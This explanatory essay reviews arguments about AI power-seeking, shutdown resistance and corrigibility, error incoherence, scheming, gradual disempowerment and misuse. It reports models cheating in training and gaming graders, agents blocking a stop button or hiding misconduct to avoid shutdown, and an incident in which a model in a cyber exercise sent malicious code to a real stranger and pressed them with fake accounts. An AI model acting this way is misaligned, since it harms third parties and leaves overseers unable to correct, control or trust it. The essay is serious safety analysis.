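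An agent may also have other reasons not to pursue a useful means. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives the example of someone who would find a billion dollars useful but doesn't try to earn it because it would take too much time. People sometimes reply that a superintelligence could get power with few drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires, which the argument was supposed to leave open. That answer seems right about time and moral scruples, but it is less convincing about the risk of failure, which should shrink as an agent becomes more able, whatever it wants.

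Competing goals also limit how much power an agent pursues. Most people work for pay, few would rob a bank, and almost nobody tries to rule the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because they would fail, but also because most people find the prospect unappealing.

Thorstad accepts that AIs will probably be somewhat misaligned. An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. He describes two kinds of misalignment that would be severe enough to support the argument for catastrophe. In *catastrophic underweighting*, the AI counts some kinds of human disempowerment as far less bad than it should. In *rapid swamping*, the AI values some other goal so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs the harm of disempowering people.

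Suppose an AI gains one point per paperclip and should count human disempowerment as a loss of a million points. An AI that underweights disempowerment, counting it as a loss of only ten points, would accept it in return for eleven paperclips. An AI that counts the full million would refuse that trade, but would still take over if it could then make ten million paperclips, because their value would swamp the loss. Giving the AI more goals fixes underweighting only if one of them gives enough weight to people's control over their own future. More goals can also make swamping more likely, since any of the new ones might be impossible to satisfy.

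Thorstad doubts that AIs will be this badly misaligned. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an AI that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumours to test treatments. When Thorstad put this plan to OpenAI's GPT-4o, the model rejected it and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that language models don't treat an instruction as their only goal, but weaker evidence about how they weigh harm when they act. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiments, models worked no harder for outcomes they said they preferred, and the late o3 snapshot kept or broke its promise depending on what it believed the grader would reward.

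### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Some researchers have tried to strengthen the case for instrumental convergence by proving a version of it. The best-known result is by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. (Alex Turner later argued that trained agents mostly don't aim at reward.) The paper models an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward, and examines which choices would be optimal under different assignments of rewards to states.

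Suppose the delivery robot can either let someone switch it off, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and choose between three others: working in the north of the city, working in the south, or waiting at the depot. There are 24 ways to assign the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these four outcomes. Shutdown has the highest value in 6 of them, so staying on is best in the other 18, or three quarters of the cases.

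The proof of the general theorem relies on swapping values. If shutdown has the highest value in an assignment, swapping that value with the value of the north, the south or the depot produces an assignment in which staying on is best. Each swap produces a different assignment, so three assignments favour staying on for every one that favours shutdown. The theorem extends this reasoning to any environment where the lasting outcomes of one choice include a relabelled copy of the lasting outcomes of another. For any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the larger set of outcomes as favour the smaller one.

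Turner and colleagues conclude that an agent maximizing its average reward over an unlimited future tends not to stay forever in any one state. A robot of this kind could still stop in the middle of a room, because it can move on later. But it can't leave shutdown, so it tends to avoid shutdown altogether.

They define the power of a state as, roughly, how well an agent could do from there on average over many possible reward functions. If the reward of each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. Staying on has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three such numbers. In this sense, the robot seeks power by staying on.

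Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others. They acknowledge that their theorem covers optimal behaviour in fully visible environments, whereas real agents see only part of their surroundings and are rarely optimal.

### Agents that do not maximize

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent behaves optimally. It requires only that the agent's decision rule be *retargetable*, meaning that changing some setting, such as the values of the outcomes, can redirect the rule from one kind of outcome to another. Suppose each setting at which a rule favours shutdown can be matched with n settings at which it favours staying on, and no setting is matched twice. Then the rule favours shutdown in at most 1 in every n + 1 settings.

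The table applies five rules to the robot's four outcomes. It shows how many of the 24 assignments make each choice more likely.

| Rule | Staying on more likely | Equally likely | Shutdown more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the highest value | 18 | 0 | 6 |
| Choose the lowest value | 18 | 0 | 6 |
| Choose at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Choose at random among all four | 24 | 0 | 0 |
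| Always shut down | 0 | 0 | 24 |

Only the last rule fails the condition, because changing the values never changes its choice. The third rule meets the condition and is a satisficer, so an agent doesn't have to be a maximizer to have the tendency.

A robot that follows the fourth rule, choosing at random, has no motive to survive, but it usually stays on because three of its four options involve staying on. If staying on became harder, the maximizer might make the extra effort, whereas the random chooser would be indifferent. The theorem therefore shows that many kinds of agent would often end up in more powerful positions, but not that they would all strive to get there.

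Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable. Their example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game set in a temple. An older algorithm called DQN explores so poorly that its agents never leave the first room, so no choice of reward can send them elsewhere. An algorithm that explores the whole temple can train agents to go wherever the rewards are. Retargetability also makes a training method useful, so developers have a reason to want it.

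### Several drives and a shared objection

Having several drives does not by itself keep an agent from being retargetable. If the agent adds up how strongly its drives favour each outcome, swapping the totals of two outcomes redirects it just as it would redirect an agent with one goal. An agent whose drives become active in different contexts may be retargetable too. Mini and colleagues could often send their maze-running mouse to a new place by changing a single number in its network.

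The robot stays on in fewer cases if every drive ranks any outcome that involves injuring someone below every outcome that doesn't. If the robot can stay on only by injuring the operator who is about to switch it off, shutdown is best under every assignment the drives allow. If the operator would let the robot wait at the depot, so that it would have to injure her only to go north or south, those two outcomes must take the values 1 and 2, which leaves four possible assignments. Shutdown is best in two of them and the depot in the other two, so the robot stays on in half the cases instead of three quarters, and it never injures anyone.

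The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies only if the agent could have the exchanged values. A defender of the argument could reply that we should count possible objections as well as possible goals, since another training run might have produced an AI without this objection. The objection might also be too narrow. A robot that refuses to injure its operator might still copy itself to another computer if it doesn't think that would harm anyone.

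### Can counting goals predict behaviour?

Thorstad argues that the original theorem does little to support the claim that AIs will disempower humanity. The theorem concerns whether an agent would avoid shutdown. Avoiding shutdown matters a great deal if the agent is already trying to take over, because people could otherwise switch it off. But an agent that wants only to save whales also has a reason to stay on, and that reason need not lead it to take control of anything else.

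He also shows that the count depends on how we divide up the outcomes. The single shutdown state could be replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave, doing something harmless in each, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the same reasoning implies that most reward functions favour going there, and so that developers could make AIs safe by telling them about Dreamland. Defenders could reply that a sensible agent would see little difference between one kind of sheep-counting and another. But an agent might also see little difference between many of the outcomes of staying on, so they can't then infer much from the fact that shutdown is a single state.

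Thorstad's third objection is that we may learn nothing about an agent's likely behaviour from rearranging its values. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't show he could easily have become one. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most rearrangements of his values would favour a crime, but he would be no more dangerous than before.

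A defender can answer that AI training is less reliable than a human upbringing. Langosco and colleagues' agent, for example, learned to collect keys it didn't need. Thorstad replies that this was a very simple system, and that training on a wide range of situations makes such mistakes less likely. This dispute is about what training produces, which the theorem can't settle. In the robot example, the three-quarters figure is a probability only if training is equally likely to produce each of the 24 assignments, and developers are trying hard to make some assignments likelier than others.

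### Agents with random desires

Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that an AI's desires are random and asks what would follow. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, and assigns every way the world might turn out a random number for how much Sia wants it. The numbers are independent and have the same expected value, and each is as likely to be a given amount above that value as below it. Sia then chooses whatever has the highest expected utility.

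In a single choice between two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. This holds even if one would give her more resources, so long as she has no further choices to make. Gallow allows Sia to care about how an outcome comes about as well as what it is. If she wants to calculate the digits of π, for example, she may prefer to keep calculating rather than stop to turn people into computers.

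Gallow does find three biases, one of which is towards actions that leave less to chance. He proves this bias on the further assumption that the random numbers follow a bell curve. Suppose Sia has three options. Two lead to a single known outcome each, and the third might lead to any of a huge number of outcomes. The third option's good and bad possibilities nearly cancel out, so its expected utility is close to average. It is best only if both of the others are below average, which happens about a quarter of the time. Each predictable option is best about 37.5% of the time.

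Sia is also biased towards keeping her present desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that will make her choose the first prize. Two of the three possible outcomes involve keeping her desires, and if she keeps them, she gets whichever of those two she now prefers. If each of the three is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two thirds of the time.

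*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals, because once an agent has given up a goal, it is not failing to pursue a goal it has. That may be right, but it doesn't remove Sia's motive in Gallow's example, because she compares the outcomes before her desires change.

The third bias is towards actions that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia can take today's prize or wait for another tomorrow, and so on for many days. She would take today's prize only if it were better than all the later ones, so she will probably wait. If Sia were in the robot's position and her desires for the four outcomes came from the same distribution, shutdown would beat all three alternatives only a quarter of the time, which agrees with Turner's count. But if staying on meant that a lottery chose between the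 north, the south and the depot, she would prefer shutdown half the time.

A preference for having more choices differs from a preference for staying alive. Gallow imagines Sia choosing between a safe option that ends the game and Russian roulette, which gives her the same choice again if she survives. She may well play roulette, because that is the only way to get more choices. Killing everyone might also leave her with fewer choices, since other people create many of the decisions we face. Even if she were somewhat more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, she might be very unlikely to do either.

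Gallow concludes that these biases support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe only weakly, if at all. His model is a good test of whether rationality alone makes agents dangerous, but it is less informative about real AIs, because their developers don't choose their desires at random and their decisions may offer far more opportunities to gain from power than his simple examples do.

### When more power is better for almost any goal

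Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds more support for instrumental convergence while assuming even less about the agent's goals. In Tarsney's model, an agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events until it reaches one of at least three possible outcomes. The agent maximizes expected utility with a random utility function. Tarsney assumes the random process doesn't favour any outcome, can produce functions close to any possible one, and almost never makes the agent indifferent to everything.

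A position in the tree gives an agent more power if the agent can bring about a wider range of lotteries from there. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. Tarsney compares a more powerful position with a less powerful one in four ways.

| What the strong position offers | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the weak one offers, and more | It is more likely to choose the strong position |
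| Every lottery the weak one offers, with room to change the probabilities slightly in any direction | It is practically certain to choose the strong position |
| A relabelled copy of what the weak one offers, and more | It is at least as likely to choose the strong position |
| A relabelled copy, with room to change the probabilities slightly in any direction | It is more likely to choose the strong position |

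The first comparison roughly covers survival. A living agent can usually choose to do nothing, so it can get the lottery its death would have produced, and it can choose other lotteries too. The second comparison may cover money, energy and computing power, if they help with whatever the agent might try. An agent would even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get them.

In practice, most choices give an agent more of one kind of power and less of another. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are four outcomes and an agent can pick one of two abilities. The first lets it eliminate one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each.

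Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes and can have one of two abilities. The first eliminates an outcome of its choice and leaves the other three equally likely. The second raises the probability of an outcome of its choice to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please gives one outcome a utility of 0 and the others 1, so its expected utility is 1 with the first ability and 5/6 with the second. An agent that is hard to please gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the others 0, so its expected utility is 1/3 with the first ability and 1/2 with the second. We therefore can't say which ability gives more power until we know what sort of goals the agent is likely to have.

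This problem mostly disappears if the agent has a good chance of *absolute power*, which is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position can be better for any utility function, and coming close is nearly as good. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence is most informative about an AI so capable that it could realistically take over, and much less informative about AIs in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people have rivals and pursuing power is risky.

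Even absolute power doesn't have to come at other people's expense. Tarsney imagines some friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but each would give way if anybody suggested something else. Each can get any pizza by suggesting it, so they all have absolute power over the order at once. Power leads to conflict when agents want different things and won't give way, as might happen between people and a misaligned AI.

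Defenders of the argument from power-seeking can reply to sceptics that they don't have to show that most AIs would seek power. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about. Defenders can also argue that developers can't be confident they have removed the tendency before they release an AI. But this reply assumes that alignment is difficult, and Tarsney's theorems don't address whether it is.

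An AI might also have an intrinsic dislike of seeking power. Tarsney accepts that a strong enough dislike could outweigh the benefits of power, so we can't be certain that an agent would seek it. But if we know nothing about the agent's goals, a dislike of power is no more likely than a liking for it, so seeking power may still be the more probable choice. This changes if training makes a dislike of power more likely. An AI with several drives would also be less inclined to take over if most of those drives weighed against the methods required.

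### Why a useful agent cares about its off switch

Shutdown is a problem even if developers can choose an AI's goals freely. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) discusses one common reaction, "If the AI does something bad, just turn it off." Turner replies that most goals favour plans that avoid shutdown, and that an AI smarter than people would anticipate their attempt and prepare for it. Developers would like an agent that works well, stops when someone presses a button, and does nothing to influence whether anyone presses it. *Corrigibility* (Soares et al., 2015) sets out the difficulty of building one.

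Suppose the delivery robot expects to earn 20 points from a day's work, and its designers offer it points for switching itself off if somebody presses the stop button. If they offer 10, the robot does better when nobody presses the button, so it has a reason to keep people away from the button. If they offer 30, it has a reason to provoke someone into pressing it. If they offer exactly 20, the robot is indifferent, but once another order raises the value of its day's work to 21, it again has a reason to keep people away from the button.

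Soares and colleagues considered setting the reward for shutdown so that it always equals what the robot expects to get by carrying on. The robot then has no reason to stop people from pressing the button or to get someone to press it, but it also has no reason to keep the button working. If replacing a corroded wire in the button took a minute away from deliveries, the robot would leave the wire alone. It might also build a helper that has no button.

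Elliott Thornley has since proved theorems that show how general the difficulty is. Given some other conditions that look harmless, an agent with complete preferences will often try to prevent or cause its shutdown button being pressed, even if that means giving up something it values. The main reason is that a slight improvement to one option is enough to end the agent's indifference. An agent that is indifferent between shutdown and a day with twenty deliveries will prefer to stay on for twenty-one. It could remain indifferent only if it didn't care about the extra delivery, but then it wouldn't be very useful.

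Thornley also proved that more patient agents will give up more to prevent shutdown. An agent that cares only about today's deliveries has little to lose from shutdown, so it won't give up much to prevent being shut down. If it cares equally about each of the next thousand days, it might give up hundreds of days' work to keep people away from the shutdown button.

These theorems apply to agents with any number of goals. If the robot combines all its drives into one complete ranking, it will usually have a preference about whether the button is pressed. A drive to let people switch it off could make it safer, but that drive would have to outweigh everything the robot expects to achieve by staying on, without being so strong that the robot seeks shutdown.

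### Removing the preference

Thornley proposes giving up completeness. The agent would have preferences between futures with the same shutdown time, but none between futures with different shutdown times. The robot would prefer delivering three parcels before a noon shutdown to delivering two, and twelve before a six o'clock shutdown to eleven. But it would have no preference between any future with a noon shutdown and any with a six o'clock shutdown. This is a preferential gap, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, so adding one more parcel to either future doesn't create a preference.

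The agent also needs a way to choose between plans without knowing when it will be shut down. Thornley suggests that it should prefer one plan to another if the first does at least as well for every possible shutdown time and better for at least one. Suppose the robot can either work normally or first spend time blocking the stop button.

| Plan | Parcels if shutdown comes at noon | Parcels if shutdown comes at six | Chance of shutdown at noon |
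|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 3 | 12 | 50% |
| Block the button first | 2 | 11 | 1% |

A robot that maximizes the expected number of parcels blocks the button, because this raises the expected number from 7.5 to about 10.9. Thornley's robot works normally, because doing so delivers one more parcel than blocking the button would, no matter when the shutdown comes. Blocking the button would make an early shutdown much less likely, but this doesn't affect the robot's decision.

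The design removes one motive for resisting people, but it doesn't make the agent harmless. If stealing a van would let the robot deliver more parcels by noon and more by six, the robot prefers to steal the van. The advantage is that people could then switch it off, but they would have to notice the theft in time, and the robot might hide the theft if discovery would interfere with its deliveries before shutdown.

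The agent may also be less useful. If an accident that destroys the robot counts as shutdown, the robot has no reason to slow down at a busy road to survive. Its designers would have to count accidents separately or give it another reason to be careful. And when the robot can either continue or stop early without giving anything up, its preferences don't favor continuing, so it may sometimes stop for no good reason.

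Developers would also have to train an AI to have these preferences. Thornley and four colleagues tried this with small agents in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024). The agents collected coins in simple grid worlds, where they could press a button to delay their shutdown. Each agent repeated the task several times and earned less reward if it kept choosing the same shutdown time. The agents learned to vary the shutdown time and to collect coins effectively whichever time they chose.

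This shows that a suitable reward can produce the intended behaviour in a simple setting, but a more capable agent trained in the same way might still have a preference about shutdown. It might vary its shutdown times only because doing so earns reward, and resist once it had a chance to prevent shutdown permanently. Even if it had no such preference at first, later training could create one, particularly if developers reward it for finishing long tasks that an early shutdown would interrupt.

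## Risks that need no maximizer

An AI that maximizes nothing and never resists shutdown could still do serious damage before anyone switches it off. It might have a destructive obsession, make a mistake, deceive its developers for the sake of one goal among many, or do exactly what a malicious person asks. Some of these dangers depend on fairly specific motives, but others, such as mistakes, require almost none.

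### Destructive behaviour without a single goal

Amodei rejects the picture of an AI with one narrow goal, but he defends a more moderate argument for existential danger.

1. AI models develop many kinds of strange and unwanted behaviour, for many different reasons.
2. Some of this behaviour will be focused and persistent, increasingly so as models learn to carry out longer tasks.
3. Some of it will be destructive, at first on a small scale.
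4. If a very capable model behaves in a way that is both persistent and destructive, and people can't reliably control it, it could threaten humanity.

A model that has read many stories about AIs rebelling might come to expect rebellion of itself. A model might also decide that people deserve extermination for how they treat animals, or that it is playing a video game and must defeat everyone else to win. Amodei doesn't count these as power-seeking, because the model isn't collecting power as a means to another end. He adds that a taste for power could itself be a personality trait that a model picks up from fiction.

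One of Anthropic's experiments shows that destructive behaviour can have odd causes. Researchers told Claude not to cheat, then trained it in environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, decided that it must be a bad person, and began to behave destructively in other ways. The researchers solved the problem by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, explaining that this would help them understand the environments. If cheating earned the same reward under both instructions, reward alone can't explain why only one of them led to wider misbehaviour.

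Zvi Mowshowitz calls Amodei's conclusion "extremely modest and obvious". It is modest, but the argument has a gap: some behaviour could be persistent and some destructive without any being both, and Amodei doesn't estimate how much will be both. A small share might be enough. Amodei imagines 50 million AI geniuses in a data centre, and if one in a million had a lasting destructive obsession, there would be 50 of them. The others might stop them, but Amodei doubts that we can rely on this, because companies train their models in similar ways, so many might fail together, and because attacking may be easier than defending. The argument therefore requires only one destructive tendency that lasts long enough for the AI to act on it.

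### Bias and variance in AI errors

Whether AI failures will be persistent is partly an empirical question. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied it by giving models the same question many times, usually at least 30, and comparing the answers with the correct one. *Bias* is how far the model's average answer is from the correct answer, and *variance* is how much its answers scatter around their average. For each question,

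error = bias² + variance.

Over a set of questions, the share of error that comes from variance is

error-incoherence = (sum of the variances) / (sum of the errors).

Suppose a model writes a program that scores 1 if it passes a test and 0 if it fails. A model that always fails has a bias² of 1 and a variance of 0, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that passes half the time has an average score of 0.5, so its bias² and variance are both 0.25 and its error-incoherence is 0.5.

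The researchers used multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real programming problems with automatic tests, and questions about AI safety. For the multiple-choice questions, they applied a similar split to the probabilities the models gave each answer. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family, all much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

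The clearest result was that the more a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different answer in nearly every sample. Harder questions take more reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate but more incoherent.

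The effect of a model's size depended on the experiment. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose, though the rise was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so the remaining error became more incoherent.

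When several attempts were averaged, variance fell roughly in inverse proportion to their number. But an AI acting in the world often can't average its attempts, because it can't undo the first one.

Hägele and colleagues infer that when advanced AIs fail at complex tasks, the failures will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their blog post, quoted in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. This kind of risk doesn't require the AI to have any particular motive, only that it be in charge of something dangerous and sometimes fail to do what it is trying to do.

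Hägele and colleagues point out an exception to this inference. If developers train a model on the wrong objective, a more capable model will pursue that objective more consistently, and bias will dominate. Their tasks had clear correct answers, so the experiments don't test this case. They conclude that research on reward hacking and badly specified goals becomes relatively more important.

### Does variance tell us anything about goals?

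In the critique, RobertM objects that the study uses "incoherence" in a technical sense and then draws conclusions about incoherence in the ordinary sense. A model with a bias of 0.000001 and a variance of 0.001 would make hardly any errors, yet nearly all of its error would be variance, and we would have learned nothing about whether it pursues goals that conflict with ours. RobertM adds that the small networks in the imitation experiment had high bias because they couldn't follow the right path, not because they were aiming somewhere else.

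In reply to the critique, a co-author of the study conceded that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. But the co-author maintained that RobertM's imaginary model would be good news, since any wrong goal it pursued would probably vary across copies or over time. RobertM also thinks that incoherence stayed level or fell with model size in most of the experiments, while the co-author thinks the relationship is complex but that the effect of task length is very robust.

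The greater variation among longer attempts may not reveal much about the models. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that for many questions, a long argument can make more of the answers look plausible than a short one can. The variation would then come from the questions, whichever model was answering.

In the pass-or-fail example, a model that passes 90% of the time has a bias² of 0.01 and a variance of 0.09, so its error-incoherence is 0.9. For a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate, so a model that deliberately sabotages a random tenth of its programs gets the same score as one that makes an innocent mistake in a tenth of them. The author replied to RobertM that a deceptive model would show up as bias because it would consistently produce an outcome nobody wanted. That is true only if the model misbehaves consistently on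 the tasks that researchers measure.

An agent can also be both disorganized and powerful. One commenter observes that Google is probably less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, though it can do far more. The study is good evidence that these models' mistakes vary more on longer tasks, but weak evidence that future AIs won't pursue dangerous goals, because it measures models' errors against a known target and not what other goals they might have.

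### Deceiving developers for one goal among several

A deceptive model may do very well on its developers' tests, so its errors are poor evidence of its goals. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) defines a *schemer* as a model that tries to score well in training to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. He estimates a roughly 25% chance that ordinary training methods would produce scheming in a somewhat better-than-human model that has coherent goals and understands its situation.

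Scheming has three requirements.

1. *Awareness of training.* The model understands the process that is training it.
2. *A goal that reaches beyond the episode.* An *episode* is roughly the period over which training pushes the model to get good results. If developers train the delivery robot on single days of work, a wish for a car-free city in ten years reaches beyond the episode.
3. *A judgment that deceiving pays.* The model concludes that scoring well now will help it gain power, and that power will serve its goal.

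An agent with several drives can meet all three requirements. Knowing that it is being trained doesn't depend on how many goals the agent has. One long-term drive is enough for the second requirement, even if the robot also has drives to deliver parcels and avoid pedestrians.

The third depends on how the drives combine. Suppose the robot values a car-free city at 100 points and thinks that hiding this wish would raise the chance of getting one by 10 percentage points. Hiding it is then worth an expected 10 points. The robot will hide the wish if its drive for honesty subtracts 4 points for doing so, but not if it subtracts 20 or rules out deception altogether.

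Scheming is harder for an agent whose drives come and go. If a robot wants a car-free city only when it sees traffic, it has no reason to hide this from a developer who questions it in a quiet depot. People with many motives can keep up a pretence for years, as undercover police officers do, but they remember why they are pretending. A model that starts each episode without memories of the last would have to conclude anew each time that it should pretend.

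Carlsmith's main reason for concern is that very many long-term goals would give a model a reason to scheme, whereas few other goals would lead it to do so well in training. But he sees several reasons why scheming might not happen. Planning a deception takes extra reasoning, which could lower the model's score. Before the model understands training, any long-term goal that lowers its reward will tend to weaken. Training may also keep changing the model's goals while it pretends, especially if those goals are a messy mix of habits and impulses that its abilities also depend on. This last problem is worst for the kind of agent shard theory describes, which can't easily protect one of its drives by scoring well.

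Scheming therefore doesn't require a maximizer, but it does require a long-term goal that stays active whenever the model has to pretend. The model must also lack an objection to deception strong enough to stop it. Deception in general requires less. Carlsmith notes that a model that seeks only reward in the current episode may also fake good behaviour, and the late o3 snapshot broke its promise when it believed the grader would score only the finished task.

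### When a model's judgment and conduct come apart

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 the cybersecurity exercise of retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on and the model's usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to press the stranger to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

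In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined why it did this. They took the model's summary of its own work from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the stranger was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. In some trials they let the model continue, with simulated tools so that nobody could be harmed. In others they asked it about the situation.

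With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. With all 16, it still went on with the attack in all 25 trials. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in only three of 25, so the instruction changed its behavior far more than the facts about harm did.

Five of the six other models in the main comparison also often continued despite saying, when asked, that an attack would do harm. But when the researchers asked only whether the stranger was real, they found a clear gap between answers and conduct in just three of the seven models.

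Mythos 5 often justified itself by claiming that the stranger was part of the simulation. It sometimes cited the date, 2026, as evidence that the world was artificial, although 2026 was the actual year. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid reason, all of which favoured the conclusion that would let the model continue. They call this *motivated reasoning* and think the motive was probably to finish the task, though they admit this is hard to establish.

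They also ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises in which the models could attack an outsider.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
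| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never completed an attack, mostly because it expected to fail, so its score of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's. Even the low scores of the newer Claude models are hard to interpret, because those models more often suspected that someone was testing their alignment. GPT-6 Astra usually stated that its tools were returning invented results, so it might behave differently in a real exercise.

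A model with several drives could produce the gap between judgment and conduct if a question activates its concern about harm and a long task activates its drive to finish. But a model that cared only about finishing could produce it too, since answering an unrelated question honestly wouldn't stop it from finishing. The model may also have known about the harm but not thought about it. In 43% to 89% of the trials where a model attacked, depending on the model, its written reasoning never considered harm to real people. As noted earlier, models don't work harder for outcomes they say they prefer, which is another reason not to treat a model's answers as a guide to what it will do.

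Whichever explanation is right, the model could behave this way with no ambition beyond finishing the exercise, because its concern for other people didn't restrain it. Anthropic describes related incidents similarly, as recklessness "in the narrow pursuit of a task". Such a model can also evade supervision without planning to. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an incident at Anthropic in which automated monitoring would probably have missed the misconduct because the model's reasoning made it look acceptable.

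### Losing influence gradually

People could also lose control of the future to AIs that do what their owners ask. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that ordinary trends and incentives could wear away human influence over the economy, government and other systems until the loss amounts to an existential catastrophe. It doesn't assume a sudden leap in AI abilities or any hostile AI.

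Suppose several delivery companies compete, and each has managers who approve the plans its AI proposes. One company stops requiring approval, and its deliveries become faster and cheaper. The others have to follow or lose their customers. The same thing happens in banks, newspapers and government offices. Each change makes sense to the people who make it, but people approve fewer and fewer decisions. As governments depend less on people's work and taxes, they may also have less reason to listen to them. By the time most people want to reverse the change, they may be unable to.

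Making the AIs satisficers would not prevent this, because the pressure comes from competition between the people and organizations that use them. Giving the AIs a drive to keep people in charge might help, but a company could prefer AIs without that drive if it slowed their work. The argument's only assumption about the AIs' motives is that they are willing to do the work people give them.

The argument for gradual disempowerment relies much more heavily on assumptions about society. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume that AI advances without interruption while people lose their influence. But if institutions decayed badly enough, they might stop paying for the research, chips and power stations that AI depends on. People might also notice the loss early and pass laws against it. Kulveit and colleagues think people can still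 prevent the outcome, but only with major reforms and international coordination.

### Obedience to the wrong people

An obedient AI is more immediately dangerous in the hands of someone who wants to do harm. Amodei argues that few people have both the motive and the ability to cause mass destruction. Someone with the skill to make a biological weapon has usually spent years in training and has a career to lose, while most people who would like to kill at random don't have the skill or the discipline. A capable AI could provide the skill and discipline these people lack.

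Suppose one person in a million has the motive for an attack and one in 100,000 has the ability. Among eight billion people, 8,000 would have the motive, but if motive and ability are independent, the expected number with both is only 0.08. If AI gave everyone the ability, all 8,000 would have both. These figures are invented, and real attackers would still face other obstacles, such as getting materials, but the risk depends on how many people gain the ability.

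A government or company that controlled very capable AIs could also use them to seize power. Workers and soldiers can refuse to take part in a coup, but AIs that always follow orders would not refuse.

Misuse requires only that an AI carry out harmful instructions. An AI that cares about people's welfare as well as following instructions can be safer, because it may refuse to help an attacker. But developers who want an AI to accept correction don't want it to overrule them whenever it thinks they are wrong. They need it to refuse some orders and still let people retrain it or switch it off.
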